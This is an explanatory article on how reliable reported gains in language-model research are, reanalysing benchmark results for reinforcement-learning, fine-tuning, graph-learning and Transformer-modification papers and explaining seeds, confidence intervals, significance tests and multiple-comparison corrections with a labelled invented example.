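The paper concludes that, among the models trained from DeepSeek's small model, only DeepScaleR showed robust, significant improvements across benchmarks. Its own figures are more favorable to some of the others. The averages and $t$ values below are calculated from its published means and standard deviations.

| Gain over the starting model (points) | AIME 2024 | $t$ | AIME 2025 | $t$ | Average of six tests |
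|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS2 | +2.6 | 0.9 | +0.4 | 0.2 | +0.6 |
| STILL-3 | +6.0 | 2.6 | +1.7 | 0.7 | +1.9 |
| II-Thought | +3.3 | 1.4 | +1.7 | 0.8 | +3.1 |
| FastCuRL | +7.6 | 3.7 | +4.7 | 2.3 | +4.5 |
| DeepScaleR | +8.3 | 3.2 | +8.0 | 3.7 | +4.6 |

FastCuRL's average gain was almost identical to DeepScaleR's. The text reports no significant improvement for STILL-3, although its $t$ of 2.6 on AIME 2024 would be significant in an ordinary test, but not after a correction for testing nine such models.

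Evaluation noise gives the gains in the last column a standard error of about 0.7 points. Adding half a point of training noise, the earlier estimate for averages over six mathematics benchmarks, still keeps the standard error below 0.9. The gains of II-Thought, FastCuRL and DeepScaleR are all more than three times that. The other four models trained from the same starting point changed by less than a point on average, though two of them were intended to give shorter answers rather than more accurate ones.

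The paper's opening figure gives a harsher impression because it compares averages of ten runs with the range of single runs. According to its caption, the improvements fall entirely within the starting model's range of variation, which suggests that the new methods are not significantly better. But an average of ten runs is much more precise than a single run. DeepScaleR's average is only 1.7 standard deviations above the starting model's, so a lucky run of the starting model could match it, but the difference between the two averages is still significant.

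### Gains that did not reach the next year's contest

Reinforcement learning had larger effects on models with no previous training in long reasoning. One of these, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 64.3 on MATH500, while two models trained from it, LIMR and Oat-Zero, scored 76.5 and 79.4.

LIMR's and Oat-Zero's gains on AIME depended on the year of the problems. LIMR scored 10.0 points higher than its starting model on the 2024 problems but 0.9 points lower on the 2025 ones. Oat-Zero gained 7.3 points on the 2024 problems and 0.1 on the 2025 ones. LIMR's 2024 gain is more than six standard errors, so rerunning the 2024 test would almost certainly confirm it.

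Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this pattern as overfitting, meaning that the developers' choices or training data suited the older problems too well. That is plausible, but each set has only 30 problems, so part of the difference could be chance variation in which problems were included. The two models also don't provide independent evidence, because they share a starting point and were tested on the same problems.

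Gains from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate written solutions, held up better. Here, most of the solutions came from a larger model. Fine-tuning a general-purpose Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to produce OpenThinker raised its score from 12.3 to 30.5 on AIME 2024 and from 7.3 to 26.0 on AIME 2025. OpenThinker also scored higher on the other four benchmarks, as did two other fine-tuned models, s1.1 and Bespoke-Stratos.

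These gains are much larger than the noise. They don't show that fine-tuning is better than reinforcement learning, because the fine-tuned models learned from a much stronger model. DeepSeek's small model had already been fine-tuned this way before the other groups applied reinforcement learning to it, which left less room for easy gains.

The next version, OpenThinker2, scored much higher on both AIME sets but fell from 88.3 to 81.6 on MATH500 and from 55.6 to 46.9 on OlympiadBench. Its announcement did not include the benchmarks on which it got worse.

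### Baselines that scored too low

A method can also appear to improve a model because the model's original score was measured too low. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. (Prabhu also worked on *A Sober Look*.) They compared each paper's score for the untrained model with the developer's official figure or the result of a standardized test. Most of the papers reported a significantly lower score. In several, even the trained model scored below the official or standardized figure for the untrained one.

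A model can lose many points without getting the mathematics wrong, because it puts its answer where the grading program doesn't check or reaches the length limit before it finishes. Training that mainly fixes such problems raises the score without improving reasoning. Chandak and colleagues argue that a better prompt, recommended sampling settings or a few worked examples could have produced much of the gain without training.

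Their first example was a surprising result from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025). Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B by rewarding its answers at random raised its MATH500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers. But the paper reported a score of 49.4 for the untrained model, compared with 64.3 in *A Sober Look*.

Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the paper, notes that some of the gain would remain even with the higher baseline. Measured from 64.3, the gain would be 6.5 points with random rewards and 14.2 with correct ones.

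These corrected gains are rough because they combine scores from two test set-ups. If the better set-up would also raise the trained model's score, the true gain is larger. To find out, someone would have to test the model before and after training under identical conditions. Chandak and colleagues instead compared published numbers, and asked authors to release their trained models and the models' individual answers so that others could check. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes this work as an attempted replication, which makes the evidence sound stronger than it is.

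The original team's follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, partly supports the criticism. It reports a prompt that improved the same model's MATH500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt. If that figure means percentage points, as the team's other figures do, changing the prompt helped almost as much as training with random rewards. The abstract of the *Spurious Rewards* paper at the 2026 ICML conference still gives the gains as 21.4 and 29.1 points. The team had presented the result as a reason for caution, because random rewards often failed to help models from other families.

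Another possible cause is contamination, meaning that Qwen's training data included benchmark problems and their solutions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the unreliable results to this. Training with random rewards might then lead the model to recall answers it had memorized. If the model were instead good at mathematics, random rewards should also raise its score on a new benchmark that could not have been in its training data.

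*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds two more explanations. Researchers may give the trained model more computation in the test than the baseline gets. Training can also teach a model to confidently answer questions it previously declined, which raises its score on a test that doesn't penalize wrong guesses.

Noise between runs could not produce a 15-point difference, because *A Sober Look* measured a standard deviation of only 0.5 points for the untrained model on MATH500.

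Other fields have similar problems. In the audit of machine learning for fluid equations, 60 of the 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard numerical method underreported that method's performance, according to Stoltz and colleagues.

### Weak baselines in graph learning

Two studies examined baselines more systematically in graph learning, where programs analyse networks of linked items. In a typical task, the items are scientific papers linked by citations, and the program assigns each paper to a field. New methods often use a language model to read the text.

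Podstawski (2026), in *Big Claims, Small Margins*, compared language-model methods with methods that need much less computation on 24 tasks from three recent studies. One of these simpler methods classifies texts by how often words appear, then adjusts its predictions to account for linked items. Podstawski tuned it using only validation data and compared it with the best language-model result in each original study. It trailed by a median of 2.3 points, and on 15 of the 24 tasks it came within 3 points of the language-model result or beat it.

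Many of the gains held up. The language-model result was significantly higher on 12 of the 22 tasks where the published figures allowed a test, and significantly lower on one. On data from the discussion site Reddit, it led by more than 10 points in both settings. Each language-model score was selected as the highest of several methods on the test set, which gave it some advantage over the single method it was compared with. Podstawski did not rerun the language-model methods.

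Podstawski also read the code that several research groups had released. One group chose its settings by test score, but in his partial reconstruction this added only 0.3 points on average and 0.9 at most. Other problems had much larger effects. One program paired most texts with the wrong categories because it read them from two files with different orders. A simple classifier got 29.1% right with this error and 80.9% with the correct pairing. The group that released this program had reported about 29% for models that use only text, and had concluded that the links were sufficient on their own. Podstawski could not establish whether the faulty program had produced the published figures.

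Baseline scores also differed widely between papers. One paper reported 94.2% for a method called GraphGPT on a set of medical articles, while another reported 81.8% on the same split of the data. The 12.5-point gap (calculated before rounding) is larger than most claimed improvements, so an author could create or remove a lead by choosing which paper to copy the baseline from. Podstawski doesn't say what caused the gap, because the two papers don't document whether they used the same configuration.

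*A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) used language models to collect 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers. In 67.1% of the papers analysed, at least one method scored significantly worse than it had in an earlier paper.

That percentage probably exaggerates the problem. A paper counts if just one of its results is too low, and papers usually contain many. If each paper had ten baselines, each with an independent 10% chance of being flagged, 65% of papers would have at least one flagged baseline. On every dataset, at most 29.6% of individual results were too low.

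Ritzert's significance tests are also lenient in some cases. He did not correct for multiple tests, assumed four runs where the number was unknown, and treated any difference as significant if neither paper gave a standard deviation. Some of the better scores may come from incompatible test conditions or be lucky results that stand out among many papers.

The low baselines can still matter. In 38.5% of cases, replacing a baseline method's score with the best one published for that method would have closed at least half of its gap to the record. Ritzert found lower rates for a group of benchmarks that already had public leaderboards, where authors can easily look up strong baselines.

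### Changes to the Transformer

Another way to check a claimed improvement is to rebuild it in a shared program and train every version the same way. In 2021, Narang and colleagues did this for more than 40 changes to the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the gains disappeared or were within the variation between seeds. It also describes the 2021 study as using a single seed, in which case that study could not have measured this variation.

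Controlled comparisons of a model with and without a new part are uncommon in the reports that accompany new models. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined 40 of these reports and found 73 claims of a new design or training technique. Only 19 of those claims came with such a comparison.

Zhao and colleagues tested 19 newer changes in a model with 1.2 billion parameters. They trained every version on the same 23 billion tokens with the same settings and scored it by its average on 12 benchmarks. Three runs of the unmodified model with different seeds scored 48.20, 48.15 and 48.53, a standard deviation of 0.21 points. They used twice that as a threshold.

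| Result in the 1.2-billion-parameter model | Number of changes | Difference from the unmodified model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Better by more than the threshold | 6 | +0.4 to +0.9 |
| Within the threshold | 7 | −0.2 to +0.3 |
| Worse by more than the threshold | 6 | −0.5 to −16.1 |

Only two of the six improvements remained significant after a correction for testing 19 changes: Softpick, which makes a model ignore weakly related tokens completely, and HybridNorm, which changes how the network rescales its intermediate results. HybridNorm then failed to train at 3 billion parameters with any of three seeds.

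Even before that failure, the evidence for HybridNorm was weaker than it looked. Zhao and colleagues had trained it once at the smaller size, and their test treated the baseline's standard deviation as exact, although it came from only three runs. A test that allows for this uncertainty gives a p-value of about 0.11, before any correction for the number of changes tested.

Softpick and another change, QK-Norm, have better support because the researchers trained each version with three seeds. Softpick scored 49.22, 49.05 and 49.31, and its worst run beat the unmodified model's best by half a point. Tests on the three-seed averages gave p-values of 0.005 for Softpick and 0.015 for QK-Norm.

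Some changes in the middle group may also help. Six of the seven scored slightly higher than the unmodified model. Zhao and colleagues tried two of those six at 3 billion parameters, where they led by 1.2 and 1.7 points. All seven of the promising changes they retrained at that size beat the unmodified model, but they trained that model only once, so an unlucky run of it could have made all seven changes look better than they are.

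A failure under a shared recipe also doesn't show that the original gain was due to luck. The recipe's settings may suit the unmodified design better than a new one, and some inventors had reported benefits in much larger models. Zhao and colleagues could implement only a reduced version of one change, which lowered the score by 2 points. Their results are good evidence of what happens when somebody adds a published change to an ordinary small model without further tuning, as many readers of the original papers would want to do.

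### A small gain with three training seeds

A gain of about a point can also hold up when models are retrained. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) proposes C3PO, a variant of the reinforcement-learning algorithm GRPO. Normally, one model writes all 16 practice answers to a problem. C3PO adds a little noise to the model's parameters to create four slightly different versions, each of which writes four answers. This is meant to produce more varied answers to learn from.

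In the paper's main table, C3PO scored an average of 1.05 points higher than GRPO across six mathematics benchmarks, using the open 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3. The researchers then compared the two methods across three training seeds. C3PO scored higher with every seed, by an average of 0.89 points (p = 0.027).

That p-value implies a 95% interval for the gain of about 0.25 to 1.5 points. The result depends on the three differences being very similar, with a standard deviation of about 0.26. If the scores varied independently with a standard deviation of half a point, the differences would typically have a standard deviation of 0.7, and a gain of 0.89 would be only 2.2 standard errors from zero. As with the gains of Fu and colleagues, shared seeds or luck could explain the narrow spread.

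The authors repeated the test themselves, with one model and one of the paper's three new methods. They report no repeat for the larger gain of 1.5 points, which came from C3PO with a Qwen model. Still, the gain they retested held across three training seeds. Gains in *DyJR* and in the work of Fu and colleagues also held, so not all small improvements in reinforcement learning are noise.

### Which papers get tested again

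The failure rate in these studies can't be used as an estimate for language-model papers in general, because nobody chose the papers at random. Chandak and colleagues picked seven that had 50,000 to 500,000 views on the social network X. Surprising results attract attention and are more likely than ordinary ones to be wrong. Zhao and colleagues selected changes to cover different parts of the Transformer and describe their list as neither complete nor random.

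Selection can also make published work look more reliable than it is. Hochlehnert and colleagues could test only models that developers had released, and Podstawski could use only studies where he could recover how the data had been split. Authors who share their models or data splits may be more careful than those who don't. Authors who retrain their own method may also be more likely to publish the result if the gain holds up.

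Ritzert's collection is the broadest, but he built it by following citations from a few chosen papers, and it covers only papers with source files on a public preprint server. It also measures how often baselines were too low, not how often the new method's advantage would disappear. A method can still beat all ten of its baselines even if the paper underrated one of them.

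## What do repeated seeds, confidence intervals and tests add, and where do they fail?

Training each method several times lets a researcher estimate how much scores vary between runs and compute a confidence interval for the difference between two methods. With only a few runs, that interval is wide.

### What three, five or ten seeds buy

Suppose a researcher trains a method with $n$ seeds and the scores have a mean of $\bar x$ and a measured standard deviation of $s$. The 95% interval for the method's true mean is

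$$\bar x \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

The multiplier $t_{n-1}$ replaces the usual 1.96 because $s$ is an estimate and can easily be much too low with only a few runs. The multiplier is 4.30 for three seeds, 2.78 for five and 2.26 for ten. With three seeds, an interval that used 1.96 would cover the true mean only about 81% of the time.

For the difference between two methods with $n$ seeds each and similar standard deviations, the interval is

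$$\pm\, t_{2n-2}\; s\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

| Seeds per method | One mean | Difference, unpaired | Difference paired by seed, correlation 0 | Difference paired by seed, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±2.5*s* | ±2.3*s* | ±3.5*s* | ±1.6*s* |
| 5 | ±1.2*s* | ±1.5*s* | ±1.8*s* | ±0.8*s* |
| 10 | ±0.7*s* | ±0.9*s* | ±1.0*s* | ±0.5*s* |

With half a point of training noise, three seeds per method give an interval of ±1.1 points around the gap, and ten give ±0.5.

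The last two columns apply when the researcher trains both methods with the same seeds and analyses the difference for each seed. Pairing helps if a seed that is lucky for one method tends to be lucky for the other, perhaps because both see the training examples in the same order. It can hurt when there are few seeds, because three differences give a poorer estimate of the noise than six separate scores do, although Bouthillier and colleagues recommend pairing even in doubtful cases on the grounds that it can't hurt. Pairing narrows the interval only if the correlation between the two methods' scores is above about 0.6 with three seeds, or 0.14 with ten.

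To plan an experiment, a researcher also needs the number of seeds that would reliably detect a gain of a given size. For 80% power, the usual approximation is

$$n = 2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

seeds per method, where $\Delta$ is the true gain and $\sigma$ the standard deviation between runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, applies this to its own standard deviation of about 5 points. A 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per method, a 3-point gain 44 and a 2-point gain 99. If $\sigma$ is half a point, the formula gives only four seeds for a 1-point gain, but it ignores the larger multipliers for small samples. Four seeds would have about 65% power, and the real requirement is six.

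A standard deviation as large as 5 points may be partly due to a short test. If so, a longer test or more answers per question would reduce it with much less compute than extra training runs.

### Five seeds for one row of the invented table

On Test X, the new method led baseline B by 0.8 points, with one training run each. Suppose somebody trains both methods with four more seeds:

| Invented scores, Test X | New method | Baseline B | Difference |
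|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 (the original runs) | 84.4 | 83.6 | +0.8 |
| Seed 2 | 83.0 | 82.8 | +0.2 |
| Seed 3 | 85.4 | 83.6 | +1.8 |
| Seed 4 | 84.6 | 84.0 | +0.6 |
| Seed 5 | 83.6 | 83.0 | +0.6 |
| **Mean** | 84.2 | 83.4 | +0.8 |
| **Standard deviation** | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Welch's t-test compares two means without assuming that both methods are equally noisy. It starts by dividing the difference between the means by its standard error:

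$$t = \frac{\bar x_1-\bar x_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1+s_2^2/n_2}} = \frac{0.8}{0.47} \approx 1.7$$

The next step is to find the threshold, which depends on the degrees of freedom, roughly the amount of information available for estimating the noise:

$$\nu \approx \frac{\left(s_1^2/n_1+s_2^2/n_2\right)^2}{\dfrac{(s_1^2/n_1)^2}{n_1-1}+\dfrac{(s_2^2/n_2)^2}{n_2-1}} \approx 6.1$$

With 6.1 degrees of freedom, the threshold for t is 2.44. The lead isn't significant (p = 0.14), and its 95% interval runs from −0.3 to +1.9 points.

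A paired t-test uses only the five differences. Their standard error is $0.60/\sqrt5 = 0.27$, so $t$ is 3.0 against a threshold of 2.78. This time the lead is significant (p = 0.04), with an interval from +0.05 to +1.55. Pairing helps here because the two columns are strongly correlated (0.81), more so than a researcher should count on.

A permutation test avoids the assumption that scores follow a bell curve. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of training with random rewards, uses one to compare two methods over five pairs of seeds. If the methods were equally good, each difference in score could just as well have had the opposite sign. Five differences have 32 possible combinations of signs, and only two of them (all positive and all negative) give a total as far from zero as the observed one. The p-value is 2/32, or 0.06. It can never be lower with five pairs, so this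 test needs at least six to reach the 5% level.

The three tests give p-values of 0.14, 0.04 and 0.06 for the same ten training runs. All three are defensible, but a researcher who tried them all and reported only the paired t-test would be selecting the most favorable result. To avoid this, the researcher has to choose the test before seeing the results.

### Resampling questions, seeds or both

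These tests treat the 500 questions as fixed, so they support a claim about the two training methods on Test X itself. A bootstrap over questions supports a different claim, about two finished models on other questions of the same kind. Bestgen describes the paired version:

1. Draw 500 questions at random from the test, allowing repeats.
2. Score both models on the questions drawn, and take the difference.
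3. Repeat this 1,000 to 5,000 times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

The method works for almost any score, including those with no simple formula for the standard error. For the two original runs, it would give about the same interval as the rule of thumb, from −2.4 to +4.0.

Researchers with several seeds sometimes average each model's results over the seeds and then resample the questions to get a confidence interval, as in *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025). The average is more precise than a single run, but the interval still leaves out training noise. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) notes this about its own intervals and also reports the result for each of its three seeds.

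*The MultiBERTs* (2021), which released many retrained copies of the language model BERT, proposed a procedure called the Multi-Bootstrap to account for noise from both seeds and questions. Each repetition draws seeds and questions at random, with repeats allowed in both, and averages the resulting scores. The two methods being compared get the same questions and, if their runs are paired, the same seeds.

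| Analysis of the 0.8-point lead | What could have come out differently | Approximate 95% interval | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap over questions, seed 1 only | Questions | −2.4 to +4.0 | One finished model is better than the other on such questions |
| Welch's t-test, five seeds | Training runs | −0.3 to +1.9 | One method is better on these 500 questions |
| Paired t-test, five seeds | Training runs | +0.05 to +1.55 | The same |
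| Two-level bootstrap, paired seeds | Both | −2.4 to +4.0 | One method is better on such questions |

Averaged over five seeds, training noise adds only about 0.07 to a variance of 2.6, so the two-level interval is hardly wider than the one for questions alone. The paired t-test gave a significant result, but the broader claim that most papers on new methods make is still unproven. Supporting that claim would require more questions, since more seeds would barely help.

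In other experiments both sources matter. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, tested four language models on questions in many languages, drawing five answers to each. For the model Gemma 2 9B, the average standard deviation was 0.95 points from resampling the test, 0.74 from drawing new answers and 1.21 from both. An analysis of the questions alone would have understated the total by about a fifth. (The new answers came from the same trained model, so this total doesn't include training noise.)

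Researchers also disagree about whether to treat seeds as noise. Sälevä and colleagues contrast Dennis Ulmer's group, which recommends judging significance from several training runs, with Steven Bethard, who argues that researchers should optimise the seed like any other setting. Bethard's approach suits someone who wants one good model to use, but it is a weaker way to compare methods because a seed's advantage on validation data carries over poorly to test data. Bajgar's group found that choosing the best of five seeds on validation data raised the expected test score by only 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations.

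### False alarms with five seeds

Many of these methods came to language-model research from an older branch of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn to play video games or control simulated robots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the seed. It then split the runs into two groups of five, which appeared to come from different algorithms (p = 0.0016).

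That example is less alarming than it looks. Ten runs can form two groups of five in 126 ways, so about six of those splits would give a significant difference even if the test worked perfectly. The p-value is also an average over tests along the whole training curve, rather than one test of the final scores.

*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) compared a program with itself, under the names "Algo1" and "Algo2", on the same simulated robot with five seeds each. Two statistical methods still found a significant difference. Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.031, and a bootstrap interval for the difference went from 259 to 1,564 reward points.

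At the 5% level, a test should find a difference between two identical algorithms once in 20 comparisons. To measure the actual rate, one study repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs of one algorithm and tested the difference between them. With five runs per group, the bootstrap gave false alarms about 10% of the time and Welch's test slightly more than 5%. The study recommends using Welch's test, setting a threshold stricter than 5%, and avoiding the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs.

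In another experiment, they compared two versions of the algorithm that really did differ. With five seeds each, the difference of 1,382 points wasn't significant under Welch's test (p = 0.1). From the spread of those runs, they calculated that ten seeds each would give about 80% power, and with ten the difference was significant. Their power calculation is for a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. For the two-sided test that gave p = 0.1, ten seeds would give about 70% power.

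Planning how many seeds to run depends on a trial experiment, which may give a misleading standard deviation. Colas and colleagues show that if the true standard deviation is 1, detecting a difference of 0.9 takes 17 seeds per method. A trial with five seeds could easily give a standard deviation of 0.6, and the researcher would then plan for only seven seeds per method.

A test also fails if it counts the wrong things as repetitions. *Probe with Participation Trophies* points out that 200 test questions are not equivalent to 200 training seeds. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) trained each model once and ran a t-test on the losses recorded during training, but warned readers to interpret it cautiously. Each training step starts from the parameters the previous step produced, so thousands of steps still count as one run.

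### Averages over many tasks

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) tested how reliable a summary score over many tasks is when it comes from only a few runs. They ran five game-playing algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew small groups of those runs to see what a typical paper would have found. Papers usually reported the median score across games from three to 20 runs, but that median was still substantially uncertain even with 50.

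They recommend the interquartile mean instead. It discards the lowest and highest quarters of all the scores and averages the rest, so a few extreme games can't dominate it. It also needs far fewer runs than the median. They compute its confidence interval with a *stratified bootstrap*, which resamples the runs separately within each game. In their checks, this interval was too narrow with three runs and good with about ten or more.

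The procedure needs changes before it is used on language models. The Atari experiments trained a separate program for each game, so luck in one game was independent of luck in another. A language model's benchmark scores usually all come from one training run, so the bootstrap has to draw whole runs and keep each run's scores together. There is also less reason to discard the lowest quarter of scores, because percentages are less prone to extreme values than game scores, and discarding it could hide a benchmark on which the new method fails.

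### Misread error bars

A table could report the new method's five scores on Test X as 84.2 ± 0.9 (standard deviation), 84.2 ± 0.4 (standard error) or 84.2 ± 1.2 (95% interval). A reader who mistakes the standard deviation for a standard error will think the mean is less certain than it is, and one who mistakes the standard error for a 95% interval will think it is more certain. With five seeds, a range of one standard error either side of the sample mean covers the true mean only about 63% of the time.

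*Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) avoids the problem by stating that its error bars are standard deviations across training seeds, not standard errors. It also shows that three seeds can be enough to distinguish two training methods. Its two methods differed by 4 to 5 points in the share of programs repaired, at least seven times the standard deviation between seeds. Welch's test gave p-values between 0.003 and 0.008 on four measures.

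Comparing different kinds of error bars can also mislead authors. *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026) trained models to find reused passages in Latin texts. On one measure, the standard deviation between three seeds was 0.029, and the 95% interval from resampling the test sentences extended about 0.025 on either side. The paper calls the two sources of variation comparable, but 0.025 is about two standard errors. One standard error was therefore about 0.013, and the standard deviation between seeds was more than twice that.

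The same paper correctly warns that overlapping intervals don't show that two models are equally good. If two independent scores have equal standard errors, their 95% intervals overlap until the gap reaches 3.9 standard errors, but the difference is already significant at 2.8. For paired results, the threshold for significance can be even lower. Bars of one standard error mislead in the opposite direction, because they separate at a gap of 2 standard errors, where the p-value is still 0.16.

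Comparing two methods requires a confidence interval for the difference between their scores. Agarwal and colleagues recommend this. They also cite "huge overlaps" between the intervals of individual algorithms as a sign that many reported improvements are spurious, but overlap alone can't establish that.

### Intervals from very small samples

A bootstrap only resamples the observed results. With three seeds, one resample in 27 contains only the lowest score, and another contains only the highest. Each occurs more often than the 2.5% that a 95% interval cuts from each end, so the interval runs from the lowest score to the highest. If scores follow a bell curve, all three fall on the same side of the true mean one time in four, so the interval covers it only 75% of the time. For the five differences on Test X, a bootstrap over seeds gives +0.4 to +1.3, much narrower than the paired t-test's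 +0.05 to +1.55.

Confidence intervals can also be unreliable when a test has few questions. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) examined intervals based on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. They drew a true accuracy at random, simulated a model's answers to a small test and checked whether each interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time. This modest shortfall grew on smaller tests, and bootstrap intervals had the same weakness.

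The formula fails completely for perfect scores. A model that answers all 30 questions correctly has an estimated standard error of zero, so its interval is 100% to 100%. For a single model, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval,

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2N} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}+\dfrac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{N}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the fraction correct, $N$ the number of questions and $z$ is 1.96. For 30 out of 30 it gives 88.6% to 100%. Their other recommendation is Bayesian. It treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely in advance, then updates this with the results. For $S$ correct answers, the outcome is a beta distribution with parameters $1+S$ and $1+N-S$, and the middle 95% of it goes from 88.8% to 99.9%.

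The Bayesian method can also give the probability that one model is better than another. On Test Y, the new method's model solved 11 of 30 problems and baseline B solved 10. If we treat the two results as independent, the probability that the new method's model has the higher true accuracy is about 60%.

The simulations favour the Bayesian intervals somewhat, because the true accuracies came from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues tried other distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the usual ones.

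For paired comparisons, they propose a more elaborate Bayesian model. In simulations with fewer than 100 questions, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that a simpler method, the Bonett–Price interval, had better worst-case coverage and fewer false positives than the Bayesian method. It adds one to each of the two counts of disagreements and two to the number of questions, then applies the normal formula. Bootstrap intervals for paired right-or-wrong answers never reached 95% coverage, even at 100 questions.

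### Many comparisons

If a new method is no better than its baseline on any of 12 independent benchmarks, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is $1-0.95^{12}$, or 46%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%, but it misses many real differences.

Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. It sorts the $m$ p-values from lowest to highest and compares the lowest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, is less strict. It limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. It finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th lowest p-value is at most $0.05k/m$, and declares the results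 with the $k$ lowest p-values significant.

Suppose five benchmarks give p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.20. At the 0.05 level, four are significant without correction, three under Benjamini–Hochberg, two under Holm and one under Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for results worth following up, but Holm is safer for a list of benchmarks on which a method definitely improves.

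A correction also depends on which tests are grouped together. *GSLM2* (2026), a study of speech models, applies Holm's method to four overall results and separately to three results from another test. *Probe with Participation Trophies* divides 290 tests into seven families of 10 to 150. Separate families are reasonable if each is used to answer a different question, but the correction limits false positives only within each family. With seven independent families and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is about 30%.

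Some authors give reasons for not correcting for multiple comparisons. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tests whether a model passes on preferences through unrelated training data. Its claim is about the overall pattern, so it treats each preference as one repetition and warns readers not to take any single interval as a separate finding. Bestgen argues that confidence intervals need no correction because they describe uncertainty and aren't tests. That holds only if nobody scans the intervals for one that excludes zero. Arawjo's software, by contrast, widens the intervals when it compares several models, so that all of them are likely to contain the true values at once.

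### "No difference" and trivial differences

Colas and colleagues stress that a non-significant result doesn't show that two methods are equal. To show that they are practically equal, a researcher has to decide in advance what range of differences is too small to matter, and then show that the confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within it. With half a point of training noise, three seeds per method give an interval of ±1.1 points, which is too wide to fit inside a range of ±0.5. Ten seeds give ±0.47, which fits only if the measured difference is almost exactly zero. Papers that remove a component and report that the score "did not change significantly" rarely have enough runs to show that the component is useless.

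Conversely, a very large test can make a trivial lead significant. With 100,000 questions and 10% disagreement, a lead of 0.2 points is enough.

### Errors that more seeds do not remove

Repeated runs usually share one set of tuned settings, which may happen to suit one method better than the other. Bouthillier and colleagues worked out the effect. If runs that share such a choice have a variance of $V$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the mean of $k$ runs has a variance of

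$$\frac{V}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho V$$

The first term shrinks as $k$ grows, but the second approaches $\rho V$. With a correlation of 0.5, an unlimited number of runs is no better than two independent ones.

They measured this on five tasks with up to 100 runs. When they changed only the initial parameters, the mean was never more precise than the mean of about two fully independent repetitions, each with its own search for settings. When they changed everything except the tuned settings, the mean was as precise as that of two to 100 independent repetitions, depending on the task. These 100 runs took 21 hours of computing, against 1,070 hours for 100 independent repetitions. Researchers can therefore make the mean much more precise without extra computing by varying the data order, the data split and other random choices along with the initial parameters.

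More runs can't correct a faulty test set-up. In the dispute over random rewards, they would only have narrowed the confidence interval around the untrained model's low score.

The choice of benchmarks also stays the same from seed to seed. *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026) resampled the tasks in its average to see how much the ranking depended on them. The top model came first in 52% of the resamples. Without one task, BoolQ, it came first in only 27%, and a rival came first in 67%.

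### Should there be a threshold at all?

Colas and colleagues defend significance tests, provided that researchers check the assumptions and use a strict threshold. A rule fixed in advance limits how often researchers mistake noise for progress and leaves them less room to argue for a result they like. Agarwal and colleagues advise against such tests because the sharp division leads people to read "non-significant" as "no effect" and "significant" as "important". They prefer to report intervals together with the size of the improvement, and Bestgen agrees. Arawjo also puts intervals first but still provides p-values because many journals and conferences expect them.

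A 95% confidence interval for a difference excludes zero exactly when the matching test is significant at the 5% level, so people who prefer intervals and people who prefer tests disagree less than they seem to. The interval also gives the range of plausible gains, but researchers still have to decide how large a gain must be to call a method better.

Bouthillier and colleagues propose a rule for deciding whether method A is better than method B. They estimate $P(A>B)$, the probability that one run of A scores higher than one run of B, as the share of pairs of runs in which A scores higher. They accept A as better if the 95% confidence interval for this probability has its lower end above 0.5 and its upper end above 0.75. By their calculation, 29 runs of each method are enough to detect a true probability of 0.75 with 95% power.

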